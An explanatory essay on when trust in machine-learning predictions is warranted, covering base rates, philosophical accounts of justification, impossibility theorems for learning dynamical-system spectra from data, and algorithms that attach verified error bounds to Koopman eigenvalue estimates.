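# When trust in the output of a learned AI system is warranted, and how it can be checked

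## What it means for trust in a prediction to be warranted

A learned predictor is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data rather than from hand-written rules. An optimisation procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit past examples. Learned predictors range from regressions that estimate house prices to large language models that answer questions. People now act on their weather forecasts, analyses of medical scans and predictions of protein structures. Trust in a result is warranted when people have evidence that the predictor is reliable for that use, rather than just a feeling of confidence, even one based on many impressive demonstrations.

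When the University of Cambridge announced his group's results in 2026, Cambridge mathematician Matthew Colbrook said it is vital to ask "how certain the models are, and how we know whether they're certain". With Igor Mezić and Alexei Stepanenko, he had constructed mathematical systems that no learning algorithm can reliably predict, even with unlimited data. The group also wrote an algorithm that computes bounds on its own error, and tried it on more than 40 years of Arctic sea-ice records.

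The second half of Colbrook's question is harder to answer. Most classifiers return a percentage with each answer, such as 97% for "malignant". But the same program produces that percentage, so we need separate evidence that it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the program is right.

### The terms, with a tumour detector as the example

A hospital might use a model to flag tumours in chest scans. The model's developers fit it to training data, which are scans that radiologists have already labelled. They hold back other labelled scans as test data and count the model's errors on those, because a model can do well on its training scans simply by memorising them. The test score is evidence of how well the model will do on the hospital's future scans only if those scans resemble the test scans. If the hospital buys a different scanner or starts to see older patients, its cases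 will differ from the test cases, which is called distribution shift.

A specification states precisely what a correct output or behaviour is. For a tumour detector, one specification could be that the label stays the same when the brightness of every pixel changes by at most 2%, whereas "find the tumours" is too vague. Verification checks the model against the specification. Validation checks whether the specification and the tests match the real use, which is necessary because a detector could pass the brightness check and still miss half the tumours.

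The computer scientist Jeannette Wing, in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the verification task as D, M ⊨ P, meaning that the model M satisfies the property P given assumptions D about the data. Ordinary program verification needs only M and P, and sometimes a description of the program's surroundings. Wing points out that D is difficult to specify because it has to describe data nobody has seen yet, and the natural assumptions to make about that data are the ones used to build the model. She suggests checking D by separate statistical means, or starting with a description small enough for a person to inspect and then refining it. Verification also covers only properties that people can formalise, and some properties they want from these systems may never be formalised.

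Some outputs come with a certificate, extra data that lets someone else check a claim about the output or about the model. The check is sound if it never accepts false claims, or accepts them only with a small stated probability. Soundness does not ensure that the claim being checked is the one that matters to, for example, a hospital using the system.

### Why a high score does not settle a single case

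Suppose the detector flags 99 of every 100 scans with a tumour (99% sensitivity) and clears 99 of every 100 scans without one (99% specificity). Suppose also that it is used on 100,000 scans in two places.

| | Mass screening (1 scan in 1,000 has a tumour) | Specialist clinic (1 in 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with a tumour | 100 | 10,000 |
| Correct alarms | 99 | 9,900 |
| False alarms | 999 | 900 |
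| Share of alarms that are right | 9% | 92% |

The program is the same in both columns, and its overall accuracy is 99% in both. In the screening programme ten out of eleven alarms are false all the same, because healthy people so outnumber the sick that 1% of them swamps 99% of the patients. With sensitivity s, specificity c and a share p of positive cases, the chance that an alarm is right is sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)), and for small p the false-alarm term dominates. The all-clears are a different matter: in screening, only about one in 99,000 is wrong. (A program that cleared every scan unread would score 99.9% accuracy there, which says something about accuracy as a measure.)

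Even the 9% is an average over everyone the detector flags. It is an average-case guarantee, which states how often a predictor is right over a population of inputs. A patient with one flagged scan would prefer a per-input guarantee, which states that this particular output is right or lies within a stated error. *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning* (2019) argues that practitioners cite high accuracy on held-out data as a reason to rely on a model's outputs, but that this aggregate figure misses the unreliability of individual predictions. It proposes a classifier that uses the labelled examples near a new input to check whether an answer is justified, and abstains when it isn't.

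People can also confuse where a prediction came from with whether it is accurate. A hospital that sends scans to an outside vendor may want to know whether the model is accurate on average, whether today's answer is right, or whether the vendor ran the model it advertised and not a cheaper one. Evidence on one of these questions is little help in answering the others. A cryptographic proof could establish that the advertised model processed the scan, but the model could still be wrong. A biopsy could show that the answer was right without showing which model produced it or how often that model is wrong.

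### Looking inside the model

According to one philosophical account of what justifies believing an output, we may rely on what we can inspect and understand. The ideal is a mathematical proof, which we believe because mathematicians can go through its steps. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, described how computers fall short of this ideal. He called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know every element of it that bears on whether to believe the result (recounted in Durán, 2025, *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*). *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) attributes the opacity of neural networks to the sheer number of functions, variables and design decisions behind an output, and to the limits on how well people can understand them.

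Advocates of transparency try to show how an algorithm reaches its output. On their view, a person is justified in believing an output if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, the path through the algorithm that led to it, and the person has reasons to think this path is the real one. This formulation comes from Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology and the account's main critic here. LIME, a widely used explanation tool, shows this path by fitting a simple model around a single prediction. For a patient whom a program has diagnosed with flu, it might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

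The strongest objection is that this is circular, because it uses the features that produced an output to justify that output. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) illustrates the objection with a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They reported an AUC of 0.954. Durán reads this as being right about 95% of the time, but AUC is the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen criminal above a randomly chosen non-criminal. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence against overfitting. Full access to the network would show how features such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth drove each classification, but that would not justify believing that someone is a criminal.

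Durán notes in a footnote that the other side could reply that an explanation might show that the network ignores everything scientifically relevant about the pictures, and so connect the output to what people know about the subject. A well-known example supports this reply. A classifier labelled a husky as a wolf because there was snow behind it, and a person who learns this has an excellent reason to stop relying on the classifier. But the premise that snow has no bearing on species came from the person, not the network. Inspection is good at finding reasons for distrust, but finding none is much weaker evidence in favour of trust, since nobody can go through millions of parameters and the explanation tool shows a simplified stand-in for them.

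### Judging the model by its reliability

The rival account does not require seeing inside the system. In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. Durán and Formanek applied the idea to computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019) and called it computational reliabilism. They explained it with an espresso machine. If a good cup came from a reliable machine that is still in the kitchen, the next cup will probably be good too. The next cup is less likely to be good if the first was a fluke from a bad machine.

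Durán has since extended the account to machine learning. He holds that an output is justified if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm has a propensity to give true outputs most of the time, which is more than a good record so far. This propensity cannot be observed directly, so he relies on technical, scientific and social indicators. For the tumour detector, the technical indicators would include error rates, tests on scans from elsewhere, and the past successes and failures of the methods used. The scientific ones would include whether its category "tumour" matches what pathologists mean by the word. The social ones would include clinical trials, replication and open argument among specialists.

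On this view, Wu and Zhang's network had the technical indicators and little else. Durán's example of a pneumonia model is more instructive because nothing about that model was absurd. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues found that it rated patients with asthma as low-risk, which was statistically correct. Physicians had assumed that it predicted risk under the same standard of care for everyone, but its predictions reflected the different care that patients with asthma had received. A doctor who sent these patients home because of their scores would have been relying on an accurate prediction of their risk under that care, when the decision depended on their risk without it.

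Computational reliabilism leaves it unclear whether trust in an individual output is warranted. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) apply the account to people working with an AI system and say explicitly that their reliability claims concern the process, not any single run of it. They add that measuring accuracy requires the true answers, which nobody has at the moment of decision. If someone did have them, the prediction would be redundant.

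### Reliable over which cases?

A success rate is always relative to a class of cases, and whether a system counts as reliable can depend on the class. Practically any image classifier is unreliable over all possible grids of pixels, most of which look like static, but the same classifier may be excellent on its own test set. Neither success rate is quite what a radiologist needs when deciding whether to trust the classifier on a particular scan.

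Judging a prediction by the system's accuracy on similar cases gives a more relevant figure, but the more similar the cases must be, the fewer there are to support it. Suppose a detector is right on 98.6% of 10,000 test scans. It is right on 99.5% of the 9,000 scans from a new scanner and 90% of the 1,000 from an old one. If today's scan came from the old scanner, 90% is the better guide. Suppose today's patient is also under 30, and the test set includes only twelve such patients scanned on the old machine. The detector got nine of them right, or 75%, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one half to nine tenths. If the class is narrowed until it contains only today's scan, there are no test results left to judge by.

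Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments with some success in the United States, though reports later found many of the claims for it inflated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. He would make reliability conditional, so that a face-recognition system proven reliable on bare faces still counts as reliable for bare faces, but users suspend their trust when people start wearing masks. This rule is sensible, but it requires someone to notice the change, and many of the shifts that matter in a hospital are less visible than masks.

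Humphreys, who had earlier given up on transparency for computational science, raised a different objection in a 2020 talk, arguing that errors can be too rare to affect a system's success rate but serious enough to make the system unreliable. A facial recognition system with an excellent record might still place an innocent person at a crime scene. Durán gives an example from conventional software. A module reused from the Ariane 4 rocket had worked every time before, but on Ariane 5 it failed to convert a 64-bit number to 16 bits, and the rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch.

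Durán's reply first separates bad luck from systematic failure. If the algorithm runs again under similar conditions and makes the same serious error, luck is a poor explanation and the indicators need revision. Users must also give up an indicator when a better one is available, and specialists may overrule the rest. In one of his examples, NarxCare, a system that scores the risk of opioid misuse, wrongly flagged a patient because her pets' prescriptions were in her name; a doctor who checked her history could have caught the error. The rerun test helps little with most image classifiers, because a trained network in ordinary use returns the same output for the same scan, so nearly every error will repeat and count as systematic. A hospital can use the other conditions to revise its trust after an error is discovered, which helps later patients. Durán doubts that his conditions cover every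 case, and suspects that any account of justification faces the same problem.

*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) accepts that a reliable model may justify a belief, but denies that such a belief is always knowledge. It compares these beliefs with beliefs based only on statistics. Someone who holds one lottery ticket in a million can be almost certain that it lost, yet many philosophers would not say she knows this before she hears the result. The paper turns to a condition called safety, which requires, roughly, that the belief could not easily have been false. Whether a belief based on a scan is safe depends on what the model would have returned on slightly different scans, rather than on its average performance over all scans.

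In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) questions whether an account of reliability can leave out an artefact's internal features. Durán's own comparison with the microscope illustrates the worry. People trust microscopes partly because the laws of optics, which explain how they work, guide how they are built and calibrated. Learned predictors have no comparably strong theory behind them.

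### Performance in place of theory

In 2017 Ali Rahimi, then at Google, told a large machine-learning conference that the field had become alchemy because it had techniques that worked but too little understanding of why. The systems have improved enormously since then, but Nguyen returns to this criticism in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. He asks why medicine isn't also called alchemy, since it too uses treatments whose mechanisms it only partly understands. He answers that biologists can usually assign a question to a level, such as the cell or the molecule, whereas it is often unclear whether a neural network's behaviour comes from individual neurons, the interaction of layers, the training procedure or the data. The features the network learns are also hard to interpret, unlike an electron's mass or a molecule's formula.

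Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, divides rigor in AI into conceptual rigor (clear terms), epistemic rigor (scientific understanding, including the ability to predict what a system will do) and operational rigor (testing, monitoring and dependable performance in use). Aeronautical engineers also test their aircraft, but theory already constrains what the aircraft can do. In deep learning, he writes, operational rigor "substitutes for" prior understanding. He allows for exceptions such as scaling laws, which predict a model's final training loss from its size, data and computing power across many orders of magnitude. But the loss is an average, so predicting it accurately does not identify the scans on which the model will fail.

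A score on a benchmark, a standard test set that developers use to compare models, indicates how well a model will perform in use only if the model did not train on the test items and has learned the intended concept. Some image classifiers have scored well without learning the intended concept, recognising cows far better on grass than on a beach. Existing theory also provides no generally dependable way to tell when a new input lies outside what the model trained on, so users may not know when to disregard the test score.

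## Proofs that some things cannot be learned reliably from data

Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko (2024) prove in *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* that, for certain questions about changing systems, no method converges to the right answer for every system in a broad class, even with unlimited data. *Nature Communications* published the work in 2026. When a learned predictor falls short, its developers usually try to get more data. In the University of Cambridge's announcement, Colbrook said AI researchers commonly assume this will eventually work, but that his group had found the assumption is often wrong. The proofs use a technique that works even on something as simple as a string of zeros and ones.

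### A toy case

Suppose an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s arrives one digit at a time, and we want to know whether it contains infinitely many 1s. No finite number of digits can settle this, so we use a weaker standard. After each digit, a procedure guesses "finitely many" or "infinitely many". It succeeds on a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on.

Even so, no procedure succeeds on every sequence. An adversary who knows the procedure can choose digits that make it fail. She starts by writing zeros. If she wrote only zeros, the right answer would be "finitely many", so a successful procedure must eventually output that. When it does, she writes a one and goes back to zeros. If she wrote only zeros from then on, the right answer would still be "finitely many", so the procedure must eventually output that again, and when it does, she writes another one. Repeating this forever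 produces a sequence with infinitely many ones, but the procedure outputs "finitely many" infinitely often, so it never settles on the right answer.

The adversary can write out a bad sequence for a deterministic procedure in advance, because the procedure always makes the same guesses on the same digits. For example, suppose a procedure guesses "infinitely many" whenever the second half of the digits so far contains a one. If the ones are at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, its guess is right after 100 digits, wrong after 200, right after 1,000 and wrong after 2,000, and it keeps switching forever.

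Two nested limits can determine whether an infinite binary sequence contains infinitely many ones. In the inner limit, a threshold m stays fixed while n grows, and the question is whether the first n digits contain at least m ones. The answer changes at most once, from no to yes, so it settles. In the outer limit, m grows, and the settled answers converge to the truth. If the sequence has infinitely many ones, they are all yes. If it has exactly seven, they are no from m = 8 onwards.

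The order of the limits matters, because if n stays fixed while m grows, the answer always ends up as "no". Raising both together, say by letting m be the square root of n, doesn't help, because that is a single procedure again and the adversary can beat it. Nobody can carry out the nested version, since each settled answer takes infinitely many digits and a "no" might still turn into a "yes". With a single limit, a user at least knows that running the method for long enough will eventually produce the right answer.

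### The Koopman operator and its spectrum

A dynamical system consists of a set of possible states and a rule F that gives the next state from the current one, xₙ₊₁ = F(xₙ). For a pendulum, the state could be its angle and speed. The learner doesn't know F and works from snapshot data, which are pairs of a state x and the state F(x) one step later.

An observable is anything we can measure about a state, such as the height of the pendulum's bob, written as a function g that assigns a number to each state. The Koopman operator K turns an observable into the same measurement taken one step later: [Kg](x) = g(F(x)). Bernard Koopman and John von Neumann introduced it in the early 1930s. It is useful because it is linear even when F is not, which means that K applied to a sum of observables gives the sum of the results. However, K acts on an infinite-dimensional space of observables.

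K multiplies some observables by a constant. These observables are called eigenfunctions, and the constants are their eigenvalues. For example, if F turns a disc by half a turn, each point's distance from the centre stays the same and its horizontal coordinate changes sign, so these two observables have eigenvalues 1 and −1. After n steps from x₀, an eigenfunction g with eigenvalue λ has the value λⁿg(x₀), where λ may be a complex number. The size of λ gives the rate of growth or decay, and its angle gives the frequency of oscillation. A forecaster who knew the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions of the Arctic ice would know its seasonal cycles and its long-term decline.

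Many systems have few exact eigenfunctions. The Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, has no eigenvalue except 1. Researchers therefore look for approximate eigenvalues. A number λ belongs to the approximate point spectrum if, for every tolerance ε > 0, some observable g of size 1 satisfies ‖Kg − λg‖ ≤ ε. If K doesn't amplify observables, the error from replacing Kⁿg with λⁿg is at most about nε, so with ε = 0.001 it is at most about 0.1 after 100 steps.

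The most widely used method for finding eigenvalues from snapshots is dynamic mode decomposition. One variant, extended dynamic mode decomposition (EDMD), replaces K with a finite matrix built from a chosen list of observables. EDMD can fail badly on easy systems, such as Colbrook and colleagues' example of a map that doubles the angle of every point on a circle. Under this map, an observable that oscillates three times around the circle becomes one that oscillates six times, then twelve, and soon it is no longer on any finite list. The matrix then gives it eigenvalue 0, as if it had died away, although its strength never changes. A different algorithm handles the doubling map, but the impossibility theorems apply to every method.

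### The adversary on a disc

One of the theorems concerns maps F from a disc to itself that are continuous, reversible and area-preserving. The learner can measure, to any precision, where F sends each point in a dense set. Colbrook and colleagues allow unlimited computing power and require only that each output uses finitely many measurements, and that two systems with the same measurements get the same output. The learner produces a sequence of outputs, numbered by sample size, network width or anything else, and succeeds if they converge to the spectrum.

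The adversary uses two systems with very different spectra. One is the half-turn, whose spectrum is {1, −1}. The other, the decoy, is the half-turn plus a small rotation that varies with distance from the centre. Its spectrum is the entire unit circle. Suppose an observable is concentrated on one thin ring and repeats j times around it. Each step of the decoy approximately multiplies this observable by a single number, and for a suitable ring these numbers come arbitrarily close to every point on the circle as j varies.

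Lecture slides by Colbrook (2025), *Adversarial Dynamics and Barriers in Operator Learning*, set out the argument step by step. The adversary first lets the learner measure the decoy. A learner that succeeds on every system must succeed on this one, so at some stage its output includes a point within distance 1 of i, the top of the unit circle. (Both 1 and −1 are about 1.41 away from i.) By then the learner has used only finitely many measurements: x₁ moves to y₁, x₂ moves to y₂, and so on.

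The adversary now swaps the system, using what Colbrook and colleagues call a "sudden change" lemma. For any finite list of such pairs inside a ring-shaped region, with all the points distinct, there is an area-preserving distortion H of the disc such that applying H, turning the disc by half a turn and undoing H sends every xⱼ to its yⱼ. Colbrook and colleagues find H by drawing nested closed curves, one through each pair. They then use a 1935 theorem by Brown and Halperin to turn the curves into concentric circles, and adjust these until yⱼ lies directly opposite xⱼ. H moves nothing outside the ring.

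The swapped system is still a half-turn in distorted coordinates, so its spectrum is {1, −1}. But it agrees with every measurement the learner used, so the learner's output at that stage is the same as before. That output is wrong for the swapped system because it includes the point near i, which is far from both 1 and −1.

The adversary puts a shrunken decoy in the smaller disc inside the ring, which these measurements didn't touch. This makes the spectrum the whole circle again, so the learner must output a point near i at some later stage. The adversary then swaps again inside a smaller ring. As the rings shrink towards the centre, the systems converge to a half-turn in distorted coordinates. The spectrum of this limit has only two points, but at infinitely many stages the learner's output also includes a point near i, which is far from both. As in the toy case, the learner fails on a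 single fixed system, which depends on the learner.

### Two obstacles

The disc shows the first obstacle, which is that the learner can't tell when it has enough data. Methods for learning K estimate averages from samples, much as one might estimate a machine's average energy by averaging its readings over time. For many systems, Birkhoff's ergodic theorem guarantees that such an average converges, but it can converge arbitrarily slowly.

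The learner can overcome this obstacle if it knows how sharply F can vary. Suppose it knows that F at most doubles the distance between any two points. Then a measurement at x also determines F to within 0.02 at every point within 0.01 of x, so the adversary can hide little between measurements. In general the learner needs a modulus of continuity, a function α such that whenever x and y are a distance d apart, F(x) and F(y) are at most α(d) apart. Every continuous F on the disc has one, but the learner has to know it.

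The second obstacle is non-normality, meaning roughly that the operator's eigenfunctions are not at right angles to each other. For systems that preserve measure (area, for example), the smallest value of ‖Kg − λg‖ over observables g of size 1 equals the distance from λ to the approximate point spectrum, so a small error for any such g means that λ is close to that spectrum. For other systems, λ can be far from it even when the error is tiny.

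An example is a row of 50 boxes in which, at each step, the contents of every box move one place to the right and the contents of the last box disappear. If the amounts double from each box to the next, then after one step every box except the first holds exactly half of what it held before, and the first, which held almost nothing, is empty. This looks like steady decay with eigenvalue 1/2, and treating it that way gives an error of less than 10⁻¹⁵. But after 50 steps all the boxes are empty, and the system's only eigenvalue is 0. The learned eigenvalue of 1/2 describes a temporary phase, called a transient, rather than the long-run behaviour.

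Colbrook and colleagues turn this into a second impossibility proof, on the interval from 0 to 1. Here F maps each subinterval in a chain onto the next, and the subintervals get shorter towards both ends. If each subinterval near the ends is half as long as its neighbour nearer the middle, the spectrum is a ring in the complex plane with inner radius about 0.71. If it is three-quarters as long, the inner radius is about 0.87. The adversary uses the first ratio until the learner's output has roughly the first radius. She then switches to the second ratio beyond the points measured so far, until the output has roughly the second radius, and keeps alternating. The proof holds even if the learner gets exact measurements and knows a bound on how much F stretches distances, so smoothness alone does not make the spectrum learnable.

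### Counting the limits

The Solvability Complexity Index, which the mathematician Anders Hansen introduced in 2011, is the smallest number of successive limits with which any method can solve a problem. The toy case has index 2. For the approximate point spectrum, the index depends on what the learner knows about the system:

| What the learner knows | Limits needed |
|---|---|
| F is continuous | 3 |
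| F is continuous, with a known modulus of continuity | 2 |
| F is continuous and preserves measure | 2 |
| F preserves measure and has a known modulus of continuity | 1, with verification |

In the general case, the learner first lets the number of snapshots grow, then the number of observables, and finally shrinks the tolerance ε to zero. A learner that knows a modulus of continuity can combine the first two limits, and it doesn't need the last if the system preserves measure. Measure preservation can be replaced by a weaker condition, which is that a known rule converts a small error into a small distance from the spectrum. Such rules exist for some systems with friction.

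The three-limit algorithm works for continuous systems on any compact space, such as a disc. The proof that two limits are too few covers only deterministic methods and systems whose states are the natural numbers. It uses a larger version of the toy case, in which the task is to decide whether all but finitely many columns of an infinite table of 0s and 1s contain infinitely many 1s. The proofs for the disc and the interval show only that one limit is too few.

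"With verification" means that each output comes with a bound on how far its points can be from the true spectrum. The bound does not guarantee that the algorithm has found the whole spectrum. Colbrook and colleagues use an algorithm of this kind to forecast sea ice.

The proof that no method can do both compares two simple systems. In one, nothing moves, and the spectrum is {1}. In the other, the only motion is in a small region near the centre, where rings turn slowly at slightly different speeds, and the spectrum is the whole circle. If that region lies between the measured points, the two systems give identical data. Both systems also preserve area and obey a known bound on stretching, so even a learner given these facts can't certify at any finite stage that its list is complete.

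Even for well-behaved systems, some questions need two limits. One is whether K has any eigenvalue other than 1, that is, whether any observable repeats, oscillates or decays in an exactly regular way. Colbrook and colleagues consider smooth, reversible, area-preserving maps on the surface of a doughnut that never more than double the distance between two points. Their proof uses maps that leave x unchanged and move y forward by f(x). If f always increases, the only eigenvalue is 1. If f is flat on some interval, however short, all the points there move by the same amount and K has other eigenvalues. No finite set of measurements can distinguish a flat stretch from a very gentle slope, so the adversary can alternate between the two.

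Some engineers train neural networks to find a few coordinates in which a complicated system behaves linearly. Such coordinates are built from exact eigenfunctions. One limit is not enough to confirm that these eigenfunctions exist, though for the same maps it is enough to compute the approximate point spectrum, with verification. Engineers who accept a fixed tolerance ε need only a known modulus of continuity, and the system doesn't have to preserve measure.

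### What the 50% figure means

Randomized methods cannot reliably learn every system in the class either. Many methods draw their data or starting values at random, so they converge on a given system with some probability. For the one-limit results, Colbrook and colleagues prove that, for any such method and any target probability above 50%, the class contains a system on which the method's chance of converging is below the target.

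A procedure can easily be right with probability 1/2 on a yes-or-no question. In the toy case, it achieves this on every sequence by tossing a coin once at the start and giving the same answer forever. If it tosses a new coin after every digit, it almost certainly never settles on an answer.

The bound applies to the probability that a method converges in the limit, and that probability comes from the method's own random choices. A method could converge with certainty on every system studied so far and still be subject to the bound, because of one system that nobody has studied. The University of Cambridge's statement that the best an algorithm can do is "50/50" is therefore easy to misread as meaning that each prediction is a coin flip or that half of all systems are unlearnable.

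### How far the results reach

Each proof builds one system to defeat one method, and the theorems don't measure how often anyone would come across such a system. Colbrook and colleagues write that these failures "are not rare edge cases", and point out that they occur in well-studied classes of systems, but the difficult members of a well-studied class can still be rare. The disc adversary, for example, needs structure at ever smaller scales around a single point, which few engineers will encounter.

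On the other hand, someone who learns from data usually doesn't know which system they have, so they want a guarantee that covers all the candidates. The theorems rule out some of these guarantees. If a vendor claimed that its method recovers the spectrum of every continuous, measure-preserving system given enough snapshots, a customer could reject the claim without running a test.

The results are also asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as data grow without limit, so they don't determine how accurate a method is with 500 months of satellite images. With that much data, a method may be excellent even if it never converges on some systems, or useless even if it provably converges.

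Finally, the proofs are about spectra. Suppose a learner predicts that each state will move to wherever the nearest measured state moved. As the measurements fill the disc, its predictions for any fixed number of steps ahead converge to the truth for every continuous F, including the adversary's. This takes only one limit, although the learner has no bound on its error unless it knows how sharply F varies. The learner can't recover the system's long-run structure in one limit, which is a narrower failure than the University of Cambridge suggests when it describes the work as mapping where "AI prediction breaks down".

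Measurements alone cannot confirm the conditions that make learning possible. A single pair of points whose distance more than doubles would refute the claim that F at most doubles distances, but no finite number of measurements can confirm it. The claim has to come from elsewhere, such as the laws of physics or the way engineers built the machine, and the same is true of preservation of measure. Wing raised a similar difficulty about the assumptions D in her verification task, which have to describe data nobody has seen yet.

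Colbrook and colleagues expect their approach to extend to other ways of learning dynamics, including several kinds of neural network, if someone can prove a suitable sudden change lemma for each. They say an analogue of the "ball of learnability" applies in each case, but they don't define the term or use it in the proofs. They also assume that the learner can observe the full state of the system, and leave the case of partial measurements open. Having only partial measurements can't make learning easier, so the impossibility results should still hold, but the possibility results might not.

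### The suggested link to chatbots

The same paper suggests that its adversarial systems may help explain hallucinations, the false but plausible statements that chatbots produce. A language model generates text one word at a time, so a sentence resembles the path of a dynamical system. Many of the adversarial systems have a continuous spread of frequencies, which is typical of chaos. Forecasts of chaotic systems are accurate at first and then go wrong because small differences grow. Similarly, a small change to a chatbot's prompt can completely change its answer.

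This is an analogy with weak points, and no theorem in the paper is about language models. The system on the disc that the learner finally fails on is a half-turn in distorted coordinates. Two steps return every point to where it started, so the system isn't chaotic. A chatbot with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum text length has finitely many states, and Colbrook and colleagues put finite systems in the easiest class, where one algorithm computes the spectrum with full error control, though the number of states is too vast for this to help in practice. Sensitivity to the prompt also doesn't imply falsehood, since two very different answers can both be true. Statistical arguments that some rate of hallucination is unavoidable work differently and don't depend on these theorems.

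### Networks that exist but that no algorithm can find

Colbrook had already worked on a limit closer to everyday machine learning. Neural networks that reconstruct images from incomplete measurements, as in some medical scanners, are often unstable, so a tiny change in the input can ruin the picture. He investigated why with Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (2022). Approximation theorems guarantee that stable and accurate networks exist for many such tasks, but they proved that for some well-behaved problems, no training algorithm can find them.

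Whether an algorithm can compute a suitable network depends on how much accuracy the user wants. For any whole number K above 2, there are problems for which a suitable network exists but no algorithm, randomised or not, can compute one correct to K digits with probability above one half. For the same problems, an algorithm can compute a network correct to K − 1 digits, but there is no limit to how much training data it may need. At K − 2 digits, a fixed number of examples is enough. So a theorem that a good network exists is not evidence that training will find it. Under extra conditions, there is an algorithm that computes stable networks.

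Bastounis, Campodonico, Hansen and colleagues applied related ideas to question answering in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024). They say an AI reasons consistently if it gives equivalent answers to equivalent questions, however the questions are worded. They prove that on some problems, including some in basic arithmetic, any AI that reasons consistently and always answers will be wrong infinitely often. The paradox is that another AI can get the same problems right if it doesn't have to handle every equivalent wording. Recognising equivalent descriptions is a known difficulty in computing. For example, one person might write 1/3 and another might supply a program that prints 0.333… for ever, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether two such descriptions give the same number.

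They also prove that detecting the wrong answers can be strictly harder than solving the original problems. They conclude that an AI that reasons consistently and is never wrong must be able to say "I don't know". Like the disc theorem, this is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often the hard problems arise in ordinary use. The ability to abstain is also of little use by itself, since a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would never be wrong.

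## Predictors that compute their own error bounds

For systems that preserve measure and have a known modulus of continuity, Colbrook and colleagues give a one-limit algorithm that attaches an error bound to each output. It uses its training snapshots to measure how far each reported pattern departs from the rule that pattern should follow. The standard method, EDMD, does not include this check.

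### What EDMD leaves out

The list of observables that the user chooses for EDMD, g₁, …, g_N, is called a dictionary. Write ⟨f, g⟩ for the average, over states, of f times the complex conjugate of g. From the snapshots, EDMD estimates two N × N matrices:

- G, with entries ⟨gⱼ, gᵢ⟩, compares the observables with each other.
- A, with entries ⟨Kgⱼ, gᵢ⟩, compares the observables one step later with the observables now.

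EDMD then returns the eigenvalues of G⁻¹A, the matrix that best approximates K within the dictionary. But it drops whatever part of Kg falls outside the dictionary, which is why it fails on the angle-doubling map.

*Beyond expectations* (2023) notes that spurious eigenvalues can accumulate even as the dictionary grows. *On Convergence of Extended Dynamic Mode Decomposition to the Koopman Operator* (2017) traces the difficulty to eigenfunctions that oscillate faster and faster. These functions keep the same size but average out to zero, so their eigenvalues can approach a number that isn't an eigenvalue of K.

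The remedy is a third matrix, L, with entries ⟨Kgⱼ, Kgᵢ⟩, which compares the observables one step later with each other. It needs no new data. For any combination g of the dictionary's observables, with coefficients c, expanding the square gives

‖Kg − λg‖² = c\*(L − λ̄A − λA\* + |λ|²G)c,

where the star means transpose and conjugate. The left-hand side includes the part of Kg that EDMD drops. If g has size 1, then ‖Kg − λg‖ is the residual, the error in claiming that one step multiplies g by λ. When the observables are uncorrelated and of size 1, the smallest residual for a candidate z is the square root of the smallest singular value of L − z̄A − zA\* + |z|²G.

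### A false pattern on the circle

This example uses the angle-doubling map again, with θ for the angle and a dictionary containing only the observable g = (e^{iθ} + e^{2iθ})/√2. Here, four snapshots at equally spaced angles give the same averages as the whole circle.

| Angle now | g now | Angle next | g next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | √2 | 0° | √2 |
| 90° | (−1 + i)/√2 | 180° | 0 |
| 180° | 0 | 0° | √2 |
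| 270° | (−1 − i)/√2 | 180° | 0 |

G is the average squared size of g now, (2 + 1 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1. A is the average of g next times the conjugate of g now. Only the first row contributes, so A = 2/4 = 0.5, and EDMD gives the eigenvalue 0.5. The pattern's average size never changes, but an eigenvalue of 0.5 implies that the pattern halves at every step and has almost vanished after ten.

L is the average squared size of g next, (2 + 0 + 2 + 0)/4 = 1. The squared residual is therefore 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The residual is about 0.87, nearly as large as the pattern itself, so a user would reject the claim. Averaging the squared differences between g next and half of g now, computed directly from the table, gives the same answer, (0.5 + 0.25 + 2 + 0.25)/4 = 0.75. No other λ gives a smaller residual for this observable.

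If g actually halved at each step, G and A would still be 1 and 0.5, but L would be 0.25 and the residual would be 0. EDMD never computes L, so it cannot distinguish these two cases with any amount of data.

A rotation of the circle by an angle α passes the test. It multiplies the observable e^{iθ} by e^{iα}, so G = 1, A = e^{iα} and L = 1. For λ = e^{iα}, the squared residual is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0.

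### How far ahead the bound reaches

The forecast error after n steps stays within nε, where ε is the residual, because each step adds at most ε. For two steps,

K²g − λ²g = K(Kg − λg) + λ(Kg − λg).

If K doesn't amplify observables and |λ| is at most 1, each term on the right has size at most ε, so the total is at most 2ε. The same argument applies to further steps.

Since g has size 1, the bound is of little use beyond about 1/ε steps, and predicting ten times further ahead requires a residual ten times smaller. When Colbrook and colleagues analysed Arctic sea ice in ten-year windows, the largest residual among the patterns for the mean and the yearly cycle was 0.048. With monthly steps, that gives a bound of 0.29 after six months and more than 1 after 21 months. The actual error may be much smaller, because the bound assumes the errors never cancel.

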